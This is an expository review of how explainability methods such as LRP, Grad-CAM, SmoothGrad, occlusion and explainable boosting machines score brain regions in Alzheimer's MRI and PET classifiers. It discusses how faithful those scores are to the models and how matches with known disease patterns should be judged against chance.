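Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and occlusion produce a value for every voxel, and a scan can have millions of voxels. To get regional scores, researchers warp each scan to fit a standard brain, overlay an anatomical atlas that labels each voxel with a region, and take the mean or sum of the values in each region. The ranking of regions may depend on which they use.

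Suppose a hippocampus of 4 cm³ has a mean score of 0.9 and a frontal region of 200 cm³ has a mean score of 0.2. The hippocampus ranks first by mean score, which is 4.5 times that of the frontal region. The frontal region ranks first by summed score, because its sum is 0.2 × 200 = 40, about 11 times the hippocampus's 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

Böhle and colleagues also found that a region's sum depended mostly on its size. They therefore also reported the mean, which they call relevance density, and the gain, which is a patient's value divided by the average value for healthy people in the same region. The gain was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, but also the transverse temporal gyrus, which handles hearing and is not typically affected early in Alzheimer's. When they varied β, the ten top-ranked regions changed much more for the gain than for the sum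 or the mean, probably because healthy people's relevance fell close to zero and dividing by it inflated the gain.

In Integrated Gradients and LRP, voxel scores add up to the model's output or to its difference from a baseline, so a region's sum is its share of that total. The mean measures how concentrated the evidence is within the region. Both are legitimate, but the mean favours small regions more than the sum does, and the MRI reference pattern starts with small regions (the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and amygdala). Reporting only means therefore makes a match on MRI somewhat easier to get. The mean can also hide strong evidence in a small part of a large region. If 10 cm³ of the 200 cm³ frontal region scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the region's mean would be only 0.045.

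Region borders also affect the scores. Böhle and colleagues caution that an atlas label marks a location on the standard brain and never fits an individual's anatomy perfectly, especially in a brain with atrophy. Some of the score for a shrunken hippocampus may come from the fluid beside it. MREF-AD uses broad regions. Its temporal lobe expert combines the entorhinal cortex, an early site of atrophy, with the transverse temporal gyrus. The early amyloid sites are split among three experts, with the precuneus in the parietal group, the posterior cingulate in the cingulate group and the medial orbitofrontal cortex in the frontal group. A high weight for any of these experts can't show that the early site in its group was responsible.

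### One patient or the average patient

Most of these methods explain one prediction for one person, and researchers then average the results over a group. According to the systematic review *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, group explanations can help identify features of a disease stage or subtype, while patient-level explanations can show a clinician what drove one person's diagnosis.

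Averaging relevance maps across patients can produce a pattern that fits none of them. Böhle and colleagues picked the two confidently classified patients whose LRP maps differed most. In one, the relevance lay in the hippocampus, the entorhinal area and the rest of the temporal lobe, and in the other mainly in the frontal lobe. These two were chosen because they were extremes, but an average of their maps would show both lobes as moderately important, which was true of neither patient.

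A region's average score also depends on whether the signs are kept. If high activity in a region raises the Alzheimer's logit by 1 in half the patients and low activity lowers it by 1 in the other half, the plain average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 1. Absolute values show that the region mattered but not in which direction. Gating weights are always positive, so they don't show direction even for a single patient.

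### Explanations after the fact and models built to be interpretable

Post-hoc methods, such as gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP, explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) prefer such models in principle, though these may be less accurate. They point out that post-hoc methods disagree with one another and that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate them. A readable model removes one source of error because its explanation is part of its calculation.

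The explainable boosting machine is a model of this kind. It gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

log-odds of Alzheimer's disease = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Here β is a constant starting value. Each function fⱼ is built from many small decision trees and can be plotted as a curve. If the constant is −0.5 and a patient's hippocampus adds 1.2, the ventricles add 0.4 and the frontal lobe subtracts 0.3, the log-odds are 0.8, a probability of 69%. The three regional contributions are the patient's importance scores. In *GL-ICNN* (2025), Kang, Jiskoot and colleagues define a region's group score as the average absolute value of its scores across patients.

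An explainable boosting machine takes a short table of inputs rather than a scan, so Kang and colleagues combined it with CNNs. In their 2023 version, they trained one CNN on the whole brain and used occlusion to find the ten cubes that most affected its output. They then trained a small CNN on each cube to estimate the probability of Alzheimer's disease from that cube alone. The boosting machine's inputs were these ten probabilities and the one from the whole-brain CNN. On ADNI, the combined model separated patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.944 for the whole-brain CNN alone and 0.899 for an explainable boosting machine that used the measured volumes of brain regions.

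Later versions of the approach have also performed well. The journal article, *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers* (2026), by Kang, Li and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.969 on ADNI and 0.871 on a separate group of patients and people with memory complaints but normal test results. BIGR's *New Paper! An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers* (2026), a notice from the Rotterdam research group, gives the model's name as Glo&Loc-EBM. GL-ICNN trains the CNNs and the boosting machine in alternation, which cut training time from 81.3 to 7.8 hours. Its AUROC of 0.956 did not differ significantly from that of ordinary CNNs, but the test set had only about 86 people, so the comparison could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

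The case for built-in interpretability is therefore fairly good on accuracy, but only part of the model is interpretable. In Glo&Loc-EBM, the final sum can be inspected, but each number in it comes from a CNN as opaque as any other. If the CNN for the hippocampal cube had learned to recognise a scanner from the image noise, the boosting machine would still give the hippocampus a high importance score. One of the eleven inputs covers the whole brain, so its score does not point to a region. The other ten were selected using occlusion, a post-hoc method. The inputs also overlap because all eleven estimate the same diagnosis from the same scan, so the machine could divide the credit among them in several ways with almost equal accuracy.

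Gating weights have a similar weakness, as the example of experts A and B showed. Attention weights, which some networks use to emphasise parts of their input, may have it too. Munroe and colleagues say researchers still debate whether attention weights measure importance. A boosting machine that takes measured regional volumes avoids the problem of opaque inputs, because a radiologist can check every input on the scan, but it was the least accurate of the three models in the 2023 comparison.

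## Whether the scores show what the model used

A regional importance score is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what experts expect. Experts can judge plausibility by looking at a map of the scores, but not faithfulness, because they don't know what the model used.

Suppose most of the Alzheimer's patients in a data set came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint pattern at the edge of the image, and a network learned to recognise patients by that pattern. A map that faithfully showed what the network used would highlight the edge of the image, which would look wrong and lead the researchers to discover the fault. An unfaithful method that highlights the ventricles whatever the network does would produce a map that looks right, because enlarged ventricles are a known sign of Alzheimer's disease on MRI, and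 the researchers would keep a bad model.

Maps that look wrong have led researchers to change their models. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Srinivas and Parvathi used Grad-CAM and LIME on networks that classify brain tumours. The maps suggested that some large pre-trained networks were responding to irrelevant background, so the researchers developed a small CNN instead, which reached 95.86% accuracy. Their conclusion about the large networks depends on the maps showing what those networks actually used.

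Expert knowledge sometimes can't settle which of two contradictory maps is right. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to estimate people's age from MRI and applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and to matched healthy people. In the maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles raised the age estimate more in the patients. In the maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient, it counted for less in the patients. Either result is plausible because ventricles widen both with age and in multiple sclerosis, so the network may have treated widening caused by the disease as ageing, or it may have learned to discount it. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity while LRP divides up the output, but this difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because DeepLift and Input × Gradient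 also divide up the output and they agreed with SmoothGrad.

### A test with a known answer

To find out which methods are faithful, Siegel and colleagues needed models whose evidence they already knew. Other researchers have pasted artificial lesions into scans, but this changes the images, and the model then learns to detect the pasted patterns. Siegel and colleagues left the scans alone and changed what the model had to predict. They used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a long-running health study of British volunteers, and started with ten measurements of single brain regions. For the volume of the left hippocampus, the procedure was:

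1. Collect 99 measurements of deep brain structures and remove all those of the hippocampus itself. (For regions of the cortex, the set had 444 measurements.)
2. Use principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few components, to capture what the structures share, such as head size and general atrophy.
3. Predict hippocampal volume from these components, and keep only the part that the prediction misses.
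4. Train a network to predict this remainder from the whole scan.

The correction matters because almost everything in the brain correlates with hippocampal volume. Only 11% of the voxels that correlated significantly with the measurement were in the target region before the correction, compared with 90% afterwards. Siegel and colleagues chose the number of components by looking at such correlation maps, which leaves some room for judgement.

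They then erased the target region from the scans and trained new networks on what was left. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. R² fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, a part of the striatum. It fell less for the brainstem, from 0.77 to 0.31. The check is convincing for most targets, but its precision is unclear because the manuscript gives the margin erased around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the check shows only that the signal lies within 20 mm of the hippocampus, an area that includes much of the medial temporal lobe.

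After the single regions, the second of four stages used two "artificial diseases", in which a person counted as a patient if one corrected measurement was high and another was low. One of them combined a thick postcentral gyrus (the strip of cortex that processes touch) with a small hippocampus. The networks classified these diseases with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80. These results are modest, because about three quarters of the people were controls and a model that called everyone healthy would have reached about 0.75.

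In the third stage, a network estimated the volume of white matter lesions, which software had already outlined in each person's scan. The fourth stage returned to age. No one knows which regions are the right ones for age, so Siegel and colleagues compared the 17 highest-scoring regions with 17 that a published analysis had linked to ageing. They describe this stage as a check of plausibility, and it adds little evidence on faithfulness.

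They used three measures of explanation quality:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the correct region. If a map's scores add up to 200 and 150 of that lies in the hippocampus, the value is 0.75.
- The true positive rate is the share of people for whom the correct region ranked among the top three.
- The false positive rate is the share of people for whom the map strongly highlighted tissue more than 2 cm from the correct region.

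### What the test found

SmoothGrad did well, but Grad-CAM and LRP both did badly. Those two are the most common methods in brain imaging, according to the literature reviews that Siegel and colleagues consulted. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten regional targets. The LRP column shows the lowest and highest rates among four standard sets of propagation rules.

| Target | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
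|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

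Grad-CAM's results in the table are mixed, although Siegel and colleagues write that it failed consistently. It found the caudate in 84% of people but did very badly on the hippocampus, the region that matters most for Alzheimer's disease on MRI. Taking the maps from an earlier layer with a finer grid raised detection of the hippocampus to 65% but lowered detection of the caudate to 8%, so low resolution is not the whole problem.

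SmoothGrad did worst in the postcentral gyrus, where it marked unrelated tissue in 22% of people. Its relevance mass accuracy was higher than that of every version of LRP and Grad-CAM, by a margin well beyond chance. It also located the white matter lesions best, although its maps of individual patients were less sharp there.

Siegel and colleagues then ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs with the main object outlined. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad comparatively badly. An outline only approximates what a network used, because networks also use background, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume a method that works on one kind of image will work on another.

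### Why the methods failed, and how far the result reaches

Siegel and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor performance to its reliance on late layers. In a network trained on photographs, late layers represent whole objects built from edges and parts. A white matter lesion is just a patch of unusually bright voxels, so a network may detect it in early layers.

They offer three possible causes for LRP's false positives. The standard rules favour sharp boundaries, such as those between fluid and tissue. The rules also reduce or discard the influence of inputs that lowered the output. This may do little harm in object recognition, but it can distort the explanation when a model estimates a quantity. Finally, extremely bright or dark voxels can inflate the relevance that passes through them. The first and third causes would draw relevance toward the ventricles and brainstem. The ventricles are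 among the regions usually linked to Alzheimer's on MRI, so this error could make a map look more like Alzheimer's disease than the model's evidence warrants.

Siegel and colleagues think the principle behind LRP is sound, because Input × Gradient, which is LRP with its simplest rule, performed well on the same networks. They consider the other rules badly suited to brain scans and recommend treating LRP's results as provisional until someone develops better ones. Böhle and colleagues made their Alzheimer's maps mostly with β = 0, a setting that keeps only positive inputs. Two of the four rule sets that Siegel and colleagues tested use the same rule in the middle layers, and those two marked unrelated tissue for the hippocampus target in 72% and 44% of people. This weakens the Alzheimer's maps as evidence but doesn't refute them, because the networks and tasks differ. Kerstin Ritter is an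 author of both papers.

The test has a flaw, which the supplement acknowledges. The corrected target is hippocampal volume relative to the rest of the brain. Two people with hippocampi of the same size can have different targets because their heads differ in size, and a network has to look at the rest of the brain to tell them apart. The rest of the brain predicts nothing alone, so the erasure check can't detect this use. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, carries no signal itself but helps the model by cancelling noise in another input. Some of LRP's false positives may therefore correctly show what the network used. Siegel and colleagues respond that medical explanations should highlight regions directly related to the target. That preference is sensible, but it concerns which explanations are useful, not whether LRP was wrong about the network. The results for Input × Gradient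 are a better reply, because it produced much cleaner maps of the same networks.

Siegel and colleagues got good results for SmoothGrad on maps they had smoothed and then cut to roughly the strongest 1% of voxels. These results don't cover the common practice of averaging an uncut map over an atlas region to get regional scores. Their main experiments used one type of CNN, and a second, DenseNet-121, gave the same pattern. They did not test transformers or PET scans, and their comparison left out Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and gating weights.

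### Removing regions from a trained model

Another way to check a score is to change part of the input and observe what the model does. Kwak, Stanford and Dayan (2022), in *Identifying the regional substrates predictive of Alzheimer's disease progression*, trained a CNN on grey-matter maps from ADNI to separate 110 Alzheimer's patients from 109 healthy people. They then used the unchanged network to predict which of 115 people with MCI and abnormal amyloid would develop dementia within 18 months. It was right for 73.9%, but predicting "stable" for everyone would have been right for 70.4%, since 81 of the 115 remained stable. The AUROC of 0.74 is better evidence that the network had learned something relevant.

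To measure a region's importance, Kwak and colleagues set its voxels to zero, ran the network again without retraining it, and calculated

loss = (original accuracy − accuracy without the region) ÷ original accuracy

The hippocampus, fusiform gyrus, inferior temporal gyrus and precuneus caused the largest losses. The loss a region caused was unrelated to its size (R² = 0.01). Grad-CAM maps of the same network were so diffuse that Kwak and colleagues set them aside.

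They also removed whole groups of regions based on the Braak stages, which describe how tau tangles spread from around the entorhinal cortex (stages I and II) through the limbic areas (III and IV) to the rest of the cortex (V and VI). Removing the stage III group hurt the model's performance most. Removing the stage I/II or IV group also had a large effect, and removing the stage V or VI group had a smaller one.

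This experiment gives direct evidence that the network responds to those regions, which a map alone cannot provide. Kwak and colleagues also treat agreement with the Braak stages as validation of their method, but agreement shows only that the explanations are plausible. If a network relied on the wrong regions, a faithful method should produce a ranking that disagrees with the Braak stages.

Setting voxels to zero is also a problem because zeros on a grey-matter map look like complete atrophy. If the network then predicted dementia for all 115 people, it would be right for only 34, and the loss would be 60%. That loss would reflect the network's response to an impossible brain and reveal little about how it used ordinary differences in hippocampal volume. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) raises the same concern about most Alzheimer's studies that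 use this approach, because their models were not trained on altered images.

### When several regions carry the same information

Kwak and colleagues found that most other regions contributed little and called them "redundant". They speculated that this reflects a structural reserve in the brain. A simpler explanation is that atrophy in one region usually comes with atrophy in others, so removing one region at a time understates the importance of each.

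A hypothetical model receives an abnormality value for each hippocampus, left and right, and reports Alzheimer's disease if the larger value exceeds 1. A typical patient has a value of 2 on both sides. If a researcher sets either value to 0, the other is still 2, so the output does not change. Both sides therefore get an importance of zero, although the model uses nothing else and setting both to 0 reverses the diagnosis. Shapley values avoid this particular error by giving each side half the credit.

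Removing regions in groups, as Kwak and colleagues did with the Braak stages, helps if each group contains all the regions that can replace one another, but a model may also have substitutes outside the group.

Retraining the model without the region makes the understatement worse, because the new model can learn to use the substitutes. Siegel and colleagues also had to correct their targets first because of substitutes. They point out that without the correction, a network could estimate hippocampal volume from the size of the ventricles, and nobody could tell whether a map that highlights the ventricles is right.

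### Keeping only one region

The reverse experiment keeps one region and removes everything else, to check whether that region is sufficient. It has the opposite bias and tends to overstate the region's importance, because the region gets credit for all the information it shares with the rest of the brain.

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) ran this test on NITROGEN, a transformer that takes a table of measurements and can work with missing values, in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction*. The table contained the thickness of many cortical regions, age, sex, education, spinal-fluid markers and the number of copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They trained NITROGEN and six other models on ADNI and computed permutation importance in ADNI, OASIS-3 and AIBL, an Australian study. Only four inputs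 ranked in the top 30 for every model in every data set: APOE ε4, age, and the thickness of the left and right temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes.

This result is unusually consistent, but the models had no measure of the hippocampus because the MRI inputs were all cortical thickness. Importance scores can only rank a model's inputs. Temporal pole thickness may have been a proxy for medial temporal atrophy that the inputs did not capture.

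For the sufficiency test, Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues recomputed the scores on 70% of each test set and used the remaining 30% to test the models without retraining. This stricter selection left only APOE ε4 and the left temporal pole. For NITROGEN on the 253 ADNI scans, the results were:

| Inputs kept | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Left temporal pole and all non-MRI inputs | 0.77 | 0.66 |
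| Left temporal pole only | 0.77 | 0.50 |

When given only the temporal pole, NITROGEN labelled everyone as having Alzheimer's disease. Its AUROC was still 0.77 because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people, and people with thinner temporal poles still got higher probabilities. Most of the other models also gave everyone the same label, which was "normal" for two of them. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues conclude that the temporal pole carries a reproducible signal but is not sufficient for a diagnosis.

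The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to interpret because the training data rarely included people without other MRI measurements. In ADNI, spinal-fluid markers were missing for 70% of scans, while the other types of data were nearly complete. The results from AIBL also suggest that the models handled unfamiliar inputs badly: NITROGEN reached an AUROC of 0.86 with the temporal pole alone and only 0.79 when it also had the non-MRI data. A different model, trained on the temporal pole alone, would probably set a sensible threshold. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that standard performance measures can't distinguish an uninformative input from a model that has broken down.

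### Randomizing and retraining the model

A simpler check tests only whether a map depends on the model at all. The researcher replaces the weights of a trained network with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the network had learned. In a second test, the researcher trains a network on shuffled diagnoses, which breaks the link between scans and diagnoses, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes both as tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model and the data.

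These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is good, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong region. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM passes both tests, yet in experiments by Siegel and colleagues it found the hippocampus in 6% of people.

Retraining a model tests whether its explanations are stable. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019), researchers trained a CNN on grey-matter maps to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They then froze it and trained a mask to hide parts of the scans until the CNN misclassified people it had previously classified correctly. The hidden parts show which regions the CNN relied on. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*,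 retraining the same CNN produced different explanation maps, although its performance did not change.

The instability may come from the networks rather than the maps. When many regions carry similar information, networks from different training runs can rely on different combinations of regions and reach the same accuracy, so faithful maps of those networks should differ. Either way, a match between one network's map and the known disease sites may not recur after retraining, so researchers should report how often it does.

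Stable maps are not necessarily right either. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) summarises a comparison of four methods on repeated runs of an Alzheimer's MRI network. LRP's average maps were the most repeatable, while occlusion's differed between runs by about ten times as much as those of the other three. But LRP is also the method that marked unrelated tissue in the tests of Siegel and colleagues. A method that highlights the edges of the ventricles in every network would produce very repeatable maps.

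### No equivalent test for amyloid PET

A limited literature search found no test on amyloid PET in which researchers knew the right region in advance. *Bridging Machine Learning and Clinical Diagnosis* (2024) used a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier than a neural network, to separate positive from negative florbetaben scans, with an AUROC of 0.95. LIME indicated that the regions contributing to the positive results included the temporal and orbitofrontal cortex, as expected, but also the postcentral gyrus and the thalamus, which gain amyloid late. The positive scans may have come largely from people with advanced amyloid, in whom these late regions really are abnormal. The classifier may have used them because their signal rises with that of the rest of the brain, or LIME may have been wrong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the right regions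 weren't known in advance.

The MRI results are a weak guide to amyloid PET. PET images are blurrier than MRI and show bright white matter in everyone, so a method that follows strong contrast could highlight white matter. But LRP might do better on PET than on MRI, since PET has fewer sharp edges that could distort its scores. Siegel and colleagues' design could in principle be adapted to PET by having the model predict the part of one region's SUVR that can't be predicted from the other regions. However, amyloid rises across much of the cortex together, so little may be left to predict once that shared signal is removed.

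Models that take both scans also need to be checked for whether their attribution maps assign the evidence to the right scan. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* reports that most of the attribution maps researchers tested on data from several types of scan failed to locate the key features specific to each type.

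## How agreement with known disease patterns is measured

Even a perfectly faithful map can highlight tissue unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, so researchers also compare the high-scoring regions with the reference pattern. These comparisons vary widely in strictness. Some researchers look at the map and name a few familiar regions. Others count matches in a ranked list, measure the overlap with a published map, or correlate the scores with each person's measured atrophy. A few compare the map with the plaques and tangles that a pathologist found in the same person's brain after death. A match is weak evidence if a meaningless map would probably have matched too, and for most of these comparisons researchers can estimate how well a meaningless map would do.

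### Naming familiar regions

In the weakest check, the researcher only looks at which regions scored highest on the finished map and cites earlier papers that linked those regions to Alzheimer's.

Keranmu, Aizezi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model based on multimodal MRI radiomics for Alzheimer's disease*, applied radiomics to three kinds of MRI scan from 48 patients and 62 healthy people. Radiomics describes a region by its brightness, shape and texture (how brightness varies between neighbouring voxels). A selection procedure kept 16 features, and a model that adds up their weighted values reached an AUROC of 0.989 on 34 test participants. SHAP ranked texture features of the parietal lobe highest, and Keranmu and colleagues call this ranking "highly consistent" with established evidence about the disease.

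Almost any ranking could have been described as matching known disease patterns. Before extracting features, Keranmu and colleagues limited the analysis to eight regions chosen for their links to Alzheimer's: the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex, the thalamus and the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. The model could rank only these regions, so a match was certain. The four lobes also make up most of the cortex. The visual variant of the disease would have explained a top ranking for the occipital lobe, and late amyloid buildup would have explained one for the thalamus.

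The reference pattern also changed from MRI damage to PET findings. All the inputs came from MRI, on which the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex should show the earliest and most marked damage. Those two regions supplied one selected feature each, compared with six from the parietal lobe and four from the frontal lobe. To support the parietal result, Keranmu and colleagues cite PET findings of early amyloid and reduced glucose use in the precuneus and posterior cingulate.

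The parietal result may still be right, because the patients averaged 17 out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking, and parietal atrophy is common in people that impaired. But its claimed consistency with known disease patterns is not evidence for the model, because no result would have contradicted that claim. It would have been some evidence if the researchers had listed before training which regions they expected the disease to affect and which to spare, and had included spared regions among the inputs.

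### Counting top-ranked regions

Counting matches requires a list of disease regions, and with a list it is easy to work out what chance would produce:

expected matches = top-ranked regions × regions on the list ÷ all regions

Suppose an atlas divides the brain into 120 regions and a paper reports the 12 with the highest scores. If 60 of the 120 regions have each been linked to Alzheimer's disease by at least one earlier study, random scores would give 12 × 60 ÷ 120 = 6 matches on average. If only 12 regions had been linked to the disease, random scores would give 1.2 matches on average, so six matches would be well above chance.

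| Regions on the disease list, out of 120 | Matches expected by chance among the top 12 | Probability of six or more matches by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.02% |
| 30 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 60 | 6 | 62% |

With 60 regions on the list, random scores would put at least three listed regions in the top 12 about 98.5% of the time, so a statement that "several" top regions are known disease sites is almost guaranteed to be true. These probabilities assume that regions' scores are independent. Real scores tend to be similar in neighbouring regions and in the left and right halves of the brain, so matches cluster and high counts occur by chance more often than the table shows.

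Coluzzi, Bordin and colleagues (2023) specified their target regions in *Biomarker Investigation using Multiple Brain Measures from MRI through XAI*, so the calculation can be done for a real study. They trained two networks on 692 imaging sessions from 543 OASIS-3 participants, one using the MRI scan and the other a table of the strength of the white-matter connections between regions. They applied Grad-CAM to both, averaged the maps within each of 132 regions and listed the top 20 regions for each network.

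For the MRI network, the targets were eight medial temporal regions: the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the front and back parts of the parahippocampal gyrus (the cortex beside the hippocampus) on each side. The top 20 regions included two targets, the left and right front parts of the parahippocampal gyrus. Twenty regions drawn at random would include 1.2 targets on average, and two or more about 35% of the time. The top 20 also included five parts of the cerebellum, but neither hippocampus. For the connection network, the targets were 31 regions of the default mode network, a set of linked areas that takes part in memory and includes the precuneus and posterior cingulate. The top 20 included five of them. A random draw would include 4.7 on average, and five or more 53% of the time.

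The top-20 lists don't support Coluzzi and colleagues' conclusion that Grad-CAM revealed the involvement of the target areas in both networks. A second analysis, which tested which regions had different Grad-CAM values in patients and healthy people, supports it a little better. For the MRI network, 70 of the 132 regions differed, including seven of the eight targets. Seventy regions chosen at random would include about four targets on average, and seven or more about 5% of the time. The weak match may be due to Grad-CAM rather than the network, because the method rarely located the hippocampus in tests with a known answer.

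### Overlap with a published map

Using a published map prevents researchers from choosing the disease regions after seeing the result. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022) built its reference from 77 studies of atrophy, none of which used ADNI data. Each study had used voxel-based morphometry, which tests voxel by voxel whether patients have less grey matter than healthy people. The studies covered 3,817 people and reported 773 locations of tissue loss. Wang and colleagues placed a small blurred ball at each location and kept the parts of the brain where the balls overlapped more than expected by chance.

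They then trained 32 versions of a CNN on MRI scans of 250 Alzheimer's patients and 252 healthy people from ADNI. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87.2%, and they kept the most accurate version. For each held-out scan, they made one map with each of Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map. They averaged the 502 maps from each method and measured the Dice overlap between each average map and the reference. The baseline was a linear support vector machine with 81.2% accuracy, and its weights were used as the map.

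| Map | Best Dice overlap | Smoothing that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Linear model | 0.479 | 12 mm |

If two maps cover 100 cm³ each and share 55 cm³, their Dice overlap is 2 × 55 ÷ 200 = 0.55. Whether that is good depends on what a meaningless map would score. For two random maps that cover fractions p and q of the brain:

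expected Dice = 2pq ÷ (p + q)

If two maps each cover a random 5% of a brain of one million voxels, each contains 50,000 voxels and they share about 2,500, so their Dice overlap is 2 × 2,500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05. That is too low a bar for this experiment, although it makes an overlap of 0.55 look excellent.

One reason is that the network received only grey matter. Wang and colleagues removed the white matter and ventricles from the scans, and the reference also comes from studies of grey matter, so both maps were confined to the same tissue. If grey matter makes up half the brain, a reference that covers 5% of the brain covers 10% of the grey matter, and the chance level doubles to 0.10. Because of this restriction, the experiment also can't show what a network would use if it received the whole scan, including the enlarged ventricles.

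The other reason is the search for the best settings. Wang and colleagues made 17 versions of each map, one unsmoothed and 16 smoothed by different amounts, and cut each version at 50 thresholds. They compared all 850 resulting maps per method with the reference and reported the highest Dice. A low enough threshold highlights nearly all the grey matter, and if the reference covers 10% of it, such a map scores 2 × 0.10 ÷ 1.10 = 0.18 without locating anything. Smoothing can raise the best score further, because it turns random specks into a few large blobs, some of which will happen to lie on the reference.

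Wang and colleagues defend the search because nobody knows how much blur the 77 studies and the method of combining them added to the reference. That is a fair reason to try several amounts of smoothing, but the reported figures are the best overlap each method could reach when its settings were chosen using the reference itself. They therefore overstate the agreement that settings chosen in advance would give. Smoothing alone raised the overlap by up to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and by more than 0.3 for the linear model, so the difference of 0.01 between Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM is too small to rank the two. A better design would choose the settings with one half of the 77 studies and report the overlap with the other half. It would also run the same search on maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses to measure the overlap expected by chance.

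An overlap of 0.55 can also understate the agreement, because small misalignments sharply lower the Dice overlap of small structures. If two cubes 10 mm wide are out of line by 2 mm in each direction, they share 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of their 1,000 mm³, a Dice overlap of 0.51. A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the realistic maximum is well below 1, even when there is only one known region to find. They produced 10,000 artificial scans from the brains of healthy people, brightened the hippocampus in half of them and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. After the same search over settings, the best overlap with the hippocampus was 0.804 for Integrated Gradients and 0.744 for the linear model. When all the artificial scans came from a single brain, the figures were 0.703 and 0.694, and the linear model scored higher than both LRP (0.581) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.593).

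The ADNI result is probably well above chance, but by much less than the gap between 0.55 and 0.05 suggests. The 1,699 patients in the reference include people with MCI. Some of the 77 studies examined groups whose MCI had not progressed to dementia, and one examined ten people with MCI who had little or no amyloid. Those ten did not have Alzheimer's disease under the current biological criteria, so part of the reference may show tissue loss from other causes.

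The chance level would be far higher on amyloid PET, because most of the cortex is amyloid-positive by the time of dementia. If the reference map and a random map each cover 70% of the cortex, their expected Dice overlap is 0.70, so an overlap of 0.55 would be worse than chance.

### Correlation with measured atrophy

Comparing maps with an average reference can't show whether a method responds to differences between people. A method that highlighted the hippocampus in everyone would overlap well with the reference, even if its maps carried no information about any particular patient. It would fail a test of whether people with more hippocampal shrinkage get higher hippocampal scores.

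Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a CNN on grey-matter maps from ADNI to separate 254 healthy people from 409 with MCI or Alzheimer's dementia. They had adjusted the maps for age, sex, head size and the strength of the scanner's magnet. They then used LRP to make a relevance map for each person and compared the total relevance inside the hippocampus with hippocampal volume. The correlation was about −0.86, so people with smaller hippocampi tended to have more relevance there. It was −0.87 in a German study of 474 people whose data were not used in training.

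Part of this correlation does not depend on location. LRP assigns more relevance across the whole brain to people whom the network considers ill, and ill people also tend to have small hippocampi. Dyrba and colleagues checked for this and found that relevance summed over the whole brain correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.62. Hippocampal relevance accounts for 76% of the variation in volume, compared with 38% for whole-brain relevance. The maps do carry information specific to the hippocampus, but the fair baseline for judging the −0.87 correlation is −0.62 rather than zero.

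The correlation also depended on the training run. Dyrba and colleagues trained ten more networks, each on a different 90% of the same scans. The median correlation was −0.84, but the correlations ranged from −0.88 to −0.44. Researchers who trained a single network could have reported any value in that range.

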